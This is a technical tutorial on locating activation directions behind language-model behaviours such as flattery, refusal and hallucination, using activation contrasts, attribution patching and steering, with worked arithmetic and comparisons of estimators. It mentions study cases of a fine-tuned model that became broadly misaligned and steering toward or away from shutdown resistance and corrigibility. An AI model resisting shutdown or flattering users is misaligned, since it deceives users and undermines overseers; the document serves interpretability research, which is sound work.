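# Finding the directions behind a language model's behaviour with activation contrasts and gradient attribution

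## What it means to find a direction behind a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found patterns in those numbers that track behaviours such as flattering the user, refusing a request, stating a falsehood or taking a hostile tone. In many cases the pattern is a single direction in a space of many dimensions. Anyone who knows that direction can measure how far a text moves the model along it, and can push the model further along it or back without retraining.

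Finding the right direction is difficult because many things change inside a model when it flatters instead of criticising, and not all of them are related to flattery. Two methods that need little compute narrow the search. One subtracts the model's average internal state without the behaviour from its average state with it. The other uses gradients, the slopes from calculus, to estimate how much each direction contributed to the output.

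### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and gives its size as hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation, written a, is the vector at one layer and one token position, such as the running total at the ninth token after layer 20.

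An activation a is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its entries. A direction v is an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product a · v, also called the projection of a on v, measures how far the activation lies along the arrow. It is the sum of the products of the matching entries of a and v. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such directions to sliders whose positions change with each input.

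Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream space, together with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect flattery to be represented by a single entry of the list, and a researcher looks instead for an arrow that may draw on every entry at once.

Researchers can also find many candidate directions at once by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This second, smaller network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them on any token. Each entry in the dictionary is called an SAE latent. Some latents correspond to things a person can name. Anthropic's researchers found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge.

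### Why a behaviour might have a direction

The search assumes that the model stores the behaviour along a line, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hidden state as the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. If this were exactly right, a researcher could take the state for a flattering reply, subtract the state for a reply identical except for the flattery, and be left with only the flattery vector.

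Some evidence suggests that language models represent concepts as directions, at least partly. In word vectors from 2013, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives two further arguments based on how networks are built. Much of their arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which handles linear structure with little distortion. They also rescale their activations at regular intervals, which may favour storing information in a vector's direction over its length. Neither argument proves that any particular behaviour has a direction.

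Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect evidence for and against the hypothesis that models represent features as directions. They list sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political leaning as supporting cases, each in particular models. Other features have curved representations. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B lay out the days of the week in a circle, and several models place the numbers they add along a spiral. These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. No counterexample could refute the weak version, that some features are, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They want researchers to make the claim for one feature at one place in one model, on a stated set of inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis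 Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

Whether a search finds a direction can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, using linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property along a straight line in the model's activations. Probes fitted to tell black stones from white were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers refitted them to separate the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99 per cent. The model had represented the stones linearly all along, but relative to the current player. A failed search for a "flattery direction" may therefore reflect a poor definition of flattery.

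### Scoring a behaviour and intervening on it

Showing that a direction affects a behaviour requires measuring it. The behaviour score M is a single number computed from the model's output, and a higher M means more of the behaviour. A common choice is the log-probability of one answer minus that of another.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda works through an example with GPT-2 small. The first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Nanda runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second and overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the score moves back towards "Mary", that activation carried enough of the information to change the answer. Nanda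 repeats this for every layer and position and finds that the information is at the second mention of the name in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

This procedure is activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Zhang and Nanda, 2024, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*). Patching changes the activation a by some vector δ and measures M(a + δ) − M(a).

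Patching replaces a whole activation or the output of a whole component, such as an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between token positions). Two other interventions act on a single direction.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation a while the model runs, giving a + cv, where c is the strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector for weddings and added it to the residual stream of GPT-2 XL. When they added it at the layer where it worked best, more than 90 per cent of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

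Projecting out a direction v removes the part of the activation a that lies along v, which leaves a − (a · v)v. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (3, 1), the projection a · v is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and removing it leaves (1.44, −1.08). A milder form sets the projection to its average over many prompts. If that average is 0.6, this removes only the excess of 2.0 and leaves (1.8, −0.6).

### The first-order rule

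The gradient, written g, is the vector of slopes of M with respect to the activation: entry by entry, how fast the score rises when that entry rises. Close to the current activation the score behaves almost like a straight-line function, so a small change δ shifts it by about g · δ. Putting cv in place of δ gives the rule on which all the gradient methods here depend:

change in M ≈ c (v · g)

With v = (0.6, 0.8) as before, let g = (2, 0.5), so v · g = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. Steering with strength c = 0.5 should raise the score by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. If the score is a difference of log-probabilities, this increase multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by about 2.2. We can make this prediction without running the steered model, but it holds only as long as the slope stays roughly constant over the step.

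The same rule applies to projecting out v. Setting the projection back to its average moves the activation by −2.0 along v. The slope is 1.6, so the score should fall by about 2.0 × 1.6 = 3.2. This product of slope and change in activation is an attribution. When researchers use it in place of activation patching, they call the method attribution patching.

### Differing, sensitive, responsible

"The direction behind the behaviour" can mean the direction along which activations differ when the behaviour occurs, the direction the output is sensitive to, or the direction that caused a particular output. These can be different directions. Suppose a model flatters a user about a poem, and M measures the model's preference for the flattering reply over a frank one. The figures below are invented, and the last row shows the direction from the worked example.

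| Direction | Shift in projection when the model flatters | Slope of M along the direction | Attribution (shift × slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Romantic devotion | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Praise | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Exclamation marks rank first in a contrast of activations because they differ most between flattering and frank replies, but they hardly affect the choice of reply. Ranking by gradient puts romantic devotion first because a push along that direction would make the model gush, although nothing in the conversation about the poem had activated it. Praise ranks first only when the difference in activation is multiplied by the gradient.

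Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, make the same distinction in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They write that a gradient picks out latents that could cause a completion, while attribution picks out latents that did, because these were also active. They tested attribution against activation differences on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had become misaligned more broadly. From 35 pairs of good and bad completions, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and compared them with the 100 whose activation differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. When they steered with each latent, more latents from the attribution list changed the rate of misaligned answers, and the average change was larger. The comparison is imperfect because one list came from two sets of completions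 by a single model and the other from two models, but it supports their warning that the latents whose activation differs most don't necessarily cause the behaviour.

An attribution estimates a causal effect without intervening on the model. We can measure directly whether a projection differs between two sets of texts, but the claim that this difference affects the output is causal. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between forming a representation and using it. A probe may recover a feature perfectly from activations that have no effect on later layers. To show that the model uses the feature, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. Steering tests whether the direction can change the behaviour. Projecting the direction out tests whether the behaviour depended on it in that case, which is closer to what people usually mean by a cause.

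### Why not test everything directly?

Exact patching takes a lot of computation because it needs one run of the model per candidate. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass (the sweep from output to input that computes gradients), which together take about as much computation as four runs. Nanda therefore puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch in large blocks first and subdivide only those that mattered.

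SAE latents require even more runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a dictionary of two million latents, so removing each in turn would take two million runs for a single prompt. One backward pass gives g, and the slope along any latent's direction d is then g · d. Two million dot products take far less compute than two million runs. The contrast method also takes little compute, because it needs only ordinary forward passes over the examples, however many directions one later compares with the result.

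Scores like these take little compute, so they are useful for shortlisting components to test. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposes using attribution patching as a filter and running exact patching only on the components that pass. Wrongly discarding a component is then the more serious error, because that component may never be tested, whereas a false alarm wastes only one run, as Nanda in effect observes.

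### Origins

The gradient method began with image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score a classifier gave to a class of object, computed its slope with respect to every pixel in one backward pass, and drew the sizes of the slopes as a "saliency map" of the image. They did not multiply the slopes by any change in the pixels, so the maps showed only how sensitive the score was to each pixel. Nanda's attribution patching (2023), which grew out of an unfinished project at Anthropic, computed slopes with respect to a language model's internal activations. It multiplied each slope by the difference in that activation between two runs to approximate the effect of patching it. The same year, Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which uses no gradients. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from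 those for "Love" and added the scaled difference to a new run, which changed the continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. That demonstration used one pair of prompts; Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues later averaged the difference over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

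## Choosing the behaviour score and the contrasting examples

Before computing anything, a researcher has to choose the examples to compare and a score to represent the behaviour. If either choice is poor, both methods still return a direction, but it may represent something else, such as long replies or a particular topic.

### Scoring the behaviour

The simplest score compares two single-token answers. At its last step, a language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The log-probability of a token is therefore its logit z minus a term that all tokens share, and this term cancels when we subtract one answer's log-probability from another's:

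M = log p(A) − log p(B) = z_A − z_B

This logit difference is a smooth function of the activations, so one backward pass gives its gradient. But it doesn't take any other token into account. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3 scores 0.69, and so does a model that gives them 0.02 and 0.01, even though the second model will almost certainly write something else. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a test where Gemma-2-9B-IT had to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. On some questions the model began its answer with "As", probably the start of "As a language model", instead of either letter. A logit difference would still have indicated a preference between the rewards. Recording the combined probability of the two answers alongside M reveals such cases.

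A single token rarely shows whether a reply is flattering, so a researcher may prefer to score a whole completion. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. M can then be the log-probability of a flattering reply minus that of a frank one. This score is also differentiable, because the text is fixed and the model only assigns probabilities to it. But it depends on the particular wording of each reply. If "What a wonderful poem" becomes more likely and "This is a superb piece" becomes less likely, M may rise even though the model flatters as often as before.

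A reply's total log-probability also depends on its length, because every extra token lowers the total. If the tokens average −1, a 60-token reply scores −60 and a 20-token reply scores −20. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but if a single word separates praise from criticism, that word then counts for only a sixtieth of the longer reply's score.

The third option is to let the model write freely and have a second model, the judge, grade the result. This comes closest to what people mean by the behaviour, because any wording can count. But the grade of a single completion has no usable gradient, because sampling is discrete, so a tiny change in an activation usually leaves the text unchanged and occasionally swaps a word. The average grade over many samples does have a gradient. It can be estimated by multiplying each completion's grade by the gradient of its log-probability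 and averaging, but the estimate is noisy and needs many samples. It takes less compute to have the judge sort completions into flattering and frank, and then differentiate the difference in their log-probabilities.

### How far to trust a judge

A judge model can give broken text a high score for the behaviour. When Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-IT hard towards accepting correction from humans, it agreed to a proposed change and then kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored this +3 on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers therefore had the judge grade fluency separately, from 0 to 2, and kept only the combinations of layer and steering strength for which more than 28 of the 32 replies scored at least 1 for fluency.

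The choice of scale also matters. For behaviours such as resisting shutdown, which have a real opposite, Hundia and colleagues set the score for neutral replies at 0 so that neutrality would not count as the opposite behaviour. The judge did not always follow this rule. It gave −5, the score for a strong long-term outlook, to a reply in which the model said it was incapable of wanting rewards.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, checked a judge against 23 human raters on 296 replies from four steering methods and an unsteered model. The judge and the humans ranked the five conditions in the same order, but they agreed much less on individual replies. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 for whether the reply expressed the intended concept and 0.19 for fluency. The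 fluency figure is low partly because the humans gave 77 per cent of replies the top mark, which left little variation in their scores. Such a judge can compare averages over many replies, but its label on any single reply may be wrong, which matters when those labels decide which examples go into the contrast.

A second model judge is a weak substitute for human checks. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, graded replies on 67 behaviours and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between judges from two model families. The correlation with a human's ratings ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across 15 behaviours and passed the paper's threshold of 0.70 on only four. The human was one of the paper's authors, who corrected ratings that a language model had drafted, so even this comparison is not fully independent.

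Their method of reading the grade is worth copying. They average the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of taking the single grade the judge prints. If the judge is split evenly between 2 and 3, the score is 2.5. This detects changes too small to alter the printed grade.

### Building the contrast

Paired prompts are the easiest contrast to write. Ong and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts per behaviour, each in two versions, one that expresses the behaviour and one that suppresses it. They took the difference in activation at the last prompt token. Hundia and colleagues kept the user's question the same and changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They told the model always to agree with the user in one version and to put accuracy first in the other. Because the two versions contain different instructions, the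 resulting direction may represent having been ordered to flatter, which need not be what drives flattery when nobody has asked for it. The direction also depends on how the prompts are worded. Braun compared seven types of prompt and obtained distinct directions that steered the model about equally well.

Multiple-choice pairs can differ in a single letter. The model reads a question with two options, followed by "(A)" in one copy and "(B)" in the other, and the researcher records the activation at the letter. The difference in activation then reflects the letter as well as the behaviour. If ℓ is the activation for A minus the activation for B that is due to the letter alone, and A matches the behaviour in a fraction q of the questions, the mean difference between matching and non-matching answers contains (2q − 1)ℓ. This term is 0.8ℓ at q = 0.9 and zero at q = 0.5, so Hundia and colleagues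 use datasets in which each letter matches the behaviour equally often.

Results from answer letters don't always hold for free text. Hundia and colleagues tested whether an answer's projection on the direction could be used to tell whether the answer showed the behaviour. With letters, the sign of the projection was almost always right for three of five behaviours and close to chance for the other two. With free text, the results varied widely across behaviours and models.

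For free text, researchers can sample several completions from the same prompt and divide them by whether they show the behaviour. Both groups then share the same prompt, and so the same topic. But if the model flatters in only one reply in 50, collecting 100 flattering replies takes about 5,000 samples. Hundia and colleagues avoided sampling this many by generating the two replies under opposite system prompts, then removing the system prompt before recording the activations.

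They first tried a shortcut in which another model edits an ordinary reply to add the behaviour. This works when the ordinary reply lacks the behaviour, for example when the behaviour is mentioning a landmark. It failed here because ordinary replies were often noncommittal or already showed the behaviour. In one example, the choice was between one chocolate cake today and two in two days. The supposedly patient reply contained no choice and included a remark that humans often prefer immediate gratification.

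### Why the model's own completions suit causal questions

In a language model of this kind, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. So if we feed the model the same context followed by its own completion, it recomputes the activations it had while writing, apart from rounding errors. We can then use the gradients to study the computation that produced each word.

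If someone else wrote the text, the model may assign some of its words a tiny probability. The gradient then shows what would make the model more likely to write that text, rather than why it wrote something itself. Mixing sources is worse, because if the flattering replies come from the model and the frank ones from a human, the contrast also includes the difference between their writing styles.

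The context also has to match. Hundia and colleagues remove the system prompt after generation, which changes the activations, so their pairs are better suited to building a steering direction than to explaining why the model gave those particular replies.

When completions are sampled from the same prompt, their activations are identical at every prompt token, so the mean difference there is exactly zero. The completions diverge when random sampling picks different tokens. After that point the activations differ, but partly because the model's input now includes the different words it has already generated. A mean difference over the reply therefore mixes the causes of flattery with its consequences. Gradients at the prompt tokens can still be informative, since they measure how a change there would shift the probabilities of the two replies.

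### How a topic gets into the direction

Suppose 90 per cent of the flattering examples are about cooking but only 20 per cent of the frank ones are. Let b be the shift in activation that goes with flattery and t the shift that goes with cooking. If the two simply add, the mean difference is

m = b + (0.9 − 0.2)t = b + 0.7t

If t is three times as long as b and perpendicular to it, the cooking part of m is about twice as long as the flattery part. Gathering more examples in the same proportions makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't remove the cooking part.

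Xenos and colleagues created this problem on purpose. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and sorted the example instructions into five topic clusters. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster. They built directions by grand-mean centring, which subtracts the average of all the concepts' mean activations from the target concept's mean. A judge gave the steered text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so any one low rating reduced it sharply.

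With the skewed set, the score of grand-mean centring fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine between its vector and the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means parallel, 0 means perpendicular), so about 72 per cent of the vector's squared length lay along the topic direction.

If topic labels are available, the problem is simple to fix. Xenos and colleagues used them to find the topic direction u and projected it out of the steering vector, which brought the score to 0.583. The projection also removes any part of the concept that lies along u, but that evidently did little harm here.

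The paper's own method, contrastive covariance steering, needs concept labels but no topic labels. For any direction, it takes the average squared projection of the target concept's examples, measured from the grand mean, and subtracts r times the same average for the other concepts. It keeps the k directions where this difference is largest and removes the part of the steering vector that lies outside them. Examples of the other concepts also vary by topic, so the difference is small along the topic direction and the method removes it. With the skewed set, the method scored 0.543, which is 88 per cent of its score with the natural mix. Its vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction.

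The method can only remove variation that the other concepts share. If cooking appears only in the flattering examples, the calculation can't separate cooking from flattery. The method also needs examples of several other behaviours. In a separate experiment, Xenos and colleagues found that adding five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and that performance declined between 20 and 50. They call the topic experiment a toy, and ten concepts scored by one judge are too few to predict the size of the gain for flattery or deception. But the failure it illustrates comes from averaging, so it will occur wherever the examples are unbalanced.

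Using the same prompt for both groups removes differences in the requested topic, but the replies can still differ in length, format or tone. Length is especially worth checking. When Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour and measured all the others, a single pattern, running roughly from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64 per cent of the variance in the effects. Their data don't show whether unbalanced examples contributed to this, but comparing the two groups' average lengths is easy.

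### Choosing the layer and the token

An activation can influence only the predictions at its own position and later ones, so the chosen position must come no later than the words the score measures. Within that limit, researchers have to find the best layer and position by experiment. The gradient method can postpone this choice because one backward pass gives gradients at every layer and position. For steering, a thorough search involves building a direction at each layer and testing each direction at several strengths. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at five strengths, which made 110 combinations for each behaviour and model.

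They shortened the search with a measure from Braun's work, the discriminability index d′. Project every training activation on the direction for a given layer, then divide the distance between the two groups' averages by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

If the averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. The calculation reuses the activations saved for building the direction, so it needs no further runs. Hundia and colleagues then tested two shortcuts for choosing a layer. One steers only at the layer with the highest d′. The other tries the top three layers and keeps the one that does best on validation examples. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut recovered, over five behaviours and three models of eight or nine billion parameters.

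| Activation used to build the direction | Top layer only (5 combinations) | Best of top three (15 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Average over all reply tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token, before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Last reply token | 33% | 90% |

Averaging over the reply is the safest of the three options for free text. The last reply token gave the weakest steering and the least reliable choice of layer. The medians don't show some large misses. With the last prompt token, the top-ranked layer for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best layer scored 0.97. Trying three layers is therefore worth the ten extra combinations, although in that case even the best of the three scored only 0.60.

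A high d′ is not very informative on its own, because the direction was fitted to the same examples used to calculate d′, which inflates it. It also should not be used to choose between token positions. d′ was far higher for the last prompt token (up to 29.3) than for the average over the reply (at most 6.9), but it was a less reliable guide to choosing layers at the last prompt token. One possible reason is that opposite instructions are easy to tell apart whether or not the model acts on them.

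A fixed layer is reasonable for comparing many behaviours. Ong and colleagues used one layer near the middle of each model, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, after finding the range where steering worked.

### Keeping construction, tuning and test examples apart

With each choice so far, a researcher could pick an option that looked best only by chance. Hundia and colleagues guard against this by dividing their examples into three sets. They build the directions and compute d′ on construction examples, choose the layer and strength on tuning examples, and report results on test examples used in neither step. The multiple-choice datasets had 300, 50 and 50 examples in these three sets, and the free-text ones had 128, 32 and 32. The test sets are small. An accuracy of 0.80 on 50 questions has a standard error of nearly 0.06, so a difference of 0.04 between two layers for one behaviour could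 easily be due to chance.

Xenos and colleagues only partly followed this practice. They chose k and r by cross-validation, which holds out each portion of the data in turn, but then reported the best of 11 steering strengths, chosen on the same prompts used for scoring. This inflates every method's score somewhat, so their comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

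All completions of a prompt should go in the same set, because otherwise the test partly measures whether the direction is specific to that prompt. Holding out whole topics is stricter. It also helps to detect a direction that mostly represents cooking, since such a direction should perform poorly on requests about tax law.

### Screening the prompts

A test can only detect a behaviour if its prompts give the model a reason to show it, so Ong and colleagues wanted prompts that did this without naming the behaviour. For example, a prompt for studying refusal should make refusal a plausible response without asking for it. They screened each candidate set of prompts with two checks before taking their main measurements.

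The construct check tests whether steering towards a behaviour changes the judge's score for that behaviour on these prompts. The discriminant check tests whether this effect is at least 1.5 times the largest effect on any other behaviour in a trial run. Suppose steering towards empathy raises the empathy score by 0.9. The set passes the discriminant check if the largest change in any other score is 0.5, a ratio of 1.8, but fails if the score for elaborate replies rises by 0.7, a ratio of about 1.3.

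Both checks need a working direction, so they require a pilot. A failed check may mean that the direction is poor, or that two behaviours are really linked and no rewording will separate them. Selecting prompts on which steering works also makes steering look more effective than it is on prompts in general. The screening should therefore use pilot data, and the final estimate should use fresh prompts written to the same specification.

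### Checklist

- Write down what counts as the behaviour, and what counts as its absence or its opposite.
- Use a logit difference for one-token answers and a difference in completion log-probabilities for longer ones. Confirm the result with graded free text.
- Read a sample of the judge's grades yourself, and grade fluency separately.
- For questions about cause, use the model's own completions in their original context.
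- Balance answer letters and topics across the two groups, and compare reply lengths.
- Try the three layers with the highest d′, averaging over the reply for free text.
- Split the examples by prompt before building any direction, and leave the test set alone until every setting is final.

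## Computing a direction from contrasting activations

Once a researcher has chosen the examples, the layer and the token position, they have two sets of activations, a₊ from the examples that show the behaviour and a₋ from those that don't. Several formulas compute a direction from these sets. Their results can differ greatly on the same data, because some formulas estimate how the activations change when the behaviour appears, while others find the direction that best separates the two sets.

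### Subtracting one pair, or many

Activation addition, the method Turner and colleagues used with "Love" and "Hate", needs only one pair of prompts. Run the model on each, save the activation at the chosen layer, and subtract:

v ∝ a₊ − a₋

The sign ∝ means the vector still needs scaling to length one. The vector takes only two forward passes to compute, but it contains every difference between the two prompts, including those unrelated to the behaviour.

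Contrastive activation addition, from Rimsky and colleagues, averages the difference over N pairs:

m = (1/N) Σᵢ (a₊ᵢ − a₋ᵢ)

Averaging reduces the differences that vary from pair to pair. Suppose each pair's difference is the sum of a fixed behaviour vector and a vector specific to that pair. If the pair-specific vector is three times as long as the behaviour vector and perpendicular to it, the cosine between a single difference and the behaviour vector is 1/√(1 + 3²) = 0.32. If the pair-specific vectors are also unrelated to one another, averaging over 100 pairs shrinks their contribution about tenfold and raises the cosine to 0.96. Averaging doesn't shrink differences that recur across the pairs, such as an imbalance of topic.

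The average of the differences equals the difference between the two group averages, so the direction can be computed without pairs. Pairs are still useful because they keep the groups balanced in content.

Adding m at its original length moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that m is also the single vector v that, when added to every a₋, minimises the average squared distance to the matching a₊. The gradient of that average with respect to v is 2v − 2m, which is zero only at v = m.

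Im and Li conclude that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector. It is optimal for matching activations, but their objective doesn't measure the model's output.

### Principal components

Representation engineering, as Im and Li describe it, replaces the average with the first principal component of the differences, the unit vector along which the differences vary most. The researcher subtracts m from every difference, computes the covariance matrix of the results, and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they pick the sign that makes examples of the behaviour project higher.

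Subtracting m removes what the pairs have in common. For example, if two pairs have differences (2, 4) and (2, −2), then m = (2, 1). Both differences are 2 along the first axis, so that axis has no variance. The first principal component is therefore the second axis, (0, 1), along which the differences have opposite signs. Its cosine with m is only 0.45. Reversing the sign of a random half of the differences before the calculation reduces this problem in large datasets, because the mean is then close to zero and subtracting it removes little.

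A variant takes the first principal component of the pooled activations from both groups, rather than of their differences. This finds whatever varies most in the dataset, which could easily be topic or length.

### Classifiers and discriminants

A linear classifier learns a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · a + b is positive for activations a from examples of the behaviour and negative for the rest. The weight vector, scaled to length one, is the direction. Inference-time intervention, another method in Im and Li's comparison, steers with a direction found this way, multiplied by the standard deviation of the activations along it.

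Im and Li show that w points close to the mean difference, m, early in training. If w and b start at zero, the classifier gives every example a probability of one half. The first training step then adds each a₊ to w and subtracts each a₋, all scaled equally, so with balanced groups the total is proportional to m. Later steps give more weight to examples that the classifier still gets wrong or nearly wrong, so w can turn away from m, especially when there are few examples. The final direction therefore depends on training settings such as the number of steps.

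Fisher's linear discriminant has a formula and needs no training. Let C be the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how activations vary around the average of their own group. The discriminant is

v ∝ C⁻¹m

If the entries of the activation vary independently, this divides each entry of m by the variance of the corresponding activation entry, so noisier entries get less weight. The discriminant has the highest d′ of any direction, where d′ is the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers.

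With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, C has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry of C, which gives the direction (C + λI)⁻¹m, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the differences between the variances matter less and the direction approaches that of m, so varying λ gives a continuous range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference.

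### Contrasting two models on the same text

Sometimes a behaviour appears because of fine-tuning, as in the model trained on inaccurate health information. A researcher can then feed identical texts to the original and the fine-tuned model and average the difference:

m = average over texts of (a_tuned − a_original)

Both models read the same words, so differences in wording can't contribute to m. But m contains everything the fine-tuning changed, including any shift towards medical vocabulary. A better comparison is with a second model fine-tuned on accurate health information in the same format. Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrasted two models in this way to rank SAE latents.

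Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates. A fine-tuned model's coordinates usually stay close enough to the original's for this to work. Models trained separately have unrelated coordinates, and often different numbers of dimensions, so the subtraction would first require fitting a map from one space to the other.

### Which estimators recover a known shift?

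Im and Li consider an idealised dataset in which every pair differs by the same vector v*, so a₊ᵢ = a₋ᵢ + v*. A good estimator should return v*.

| Estimator | Result when every pair differs by v* |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | v* exactly, in direction and length |
| First principal component of the differences | Undefined, because the differences don't vary |
| First principal component of the activations | The direction of greatest spread, nearly perpendicular to v* in Im and Li's illustration |
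| Classifier | Often close to v* in direction, but not reliably in length |

They then compared the four estimators on a Llama chat model with seven billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction). They steered at layer 13 throughout and used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3. For all seven behaviours, steering with the mean difference gave the highest probability to the multiple-choice answer that showed the behaviour. Averaged over the behaviours, that probability was 71 per cent with the mean difference, 56 per cent with the classifier and 53 per cent with each of the principal-component methods. The mean difference also gave the best result for all seven behaviours when they subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviour.

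Free text gave a less clear result. GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 10, and Im and Li subtracted the rating under negative steering from the rating under positive steering. The mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The classifier had the higher average over all seven, at 1.65 against 1.09, but its lead came from corrigibility, where it moved the rating by 7.58 points and the mean difference moved it by 2.28.

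The mean difference also performed badly on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer that showed the behaviour. It lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it by 1 to 12. Im and Li point out that the mean difference comes from an objective that moves activations without the behaviour towards those with it, and that this objective doesn't include the effect on activations that already have the behaviour.

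These experiments can't show which direction is best, because they didn't control for the length of the vectors. The principal components had length one, and the classifier's vector was much shorter than the mean difference. With a multiplier of at most 3, those vectors may have steered the model less than the mean difference did because they were shorter.

### Why the best direction for reading may steer badly

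Reading a behaviour means estimating from an activation whether the behaviour is present. A small example shows how the best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering. Suppose the mean difference between flattering and frank replies is m = (2, 1), and the two entries vary independently within each group, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The discriminant is then

C⁻¹m = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

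The discriminant points mostly along the second entry, where the group averages are closer together but each group varies much less. Its cosine with m is 0.55. The group averages are 2.24 standard deviations apart along the discriminant, compared with 1.24 along m. If each group follows a bell curve, a random flattering reply projects higher than a random frank one 94 per cent of the time along the discriminant and 81 per cent of the time along m.

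Suppose the behaviour score depends only on the first entry and rises by 1 for each unit increase in it, so g = (1, 0). By the first-order rule, a push of length one along v changes the score by v · g. The table also includes an intermediate direction, with λ equal to the average of the two variances, and the opposite case, in which only the second entry affects the score.

| Direction | Cosine with m | Separation (standard deviations) | Change in score if only the first entry matters | Change in score if only the second entry matters |
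|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant (λ = 0) | 0.55 | 2.24 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Intermediate (λ = 2.125) | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

In the first case the mean difference steers seven times as strongly as the discriminant, and in the second the discriminant steers about twice as strongly as the mean difference. Which is better depends on how the later layers use the activations, so we can't tell from the activations alone.

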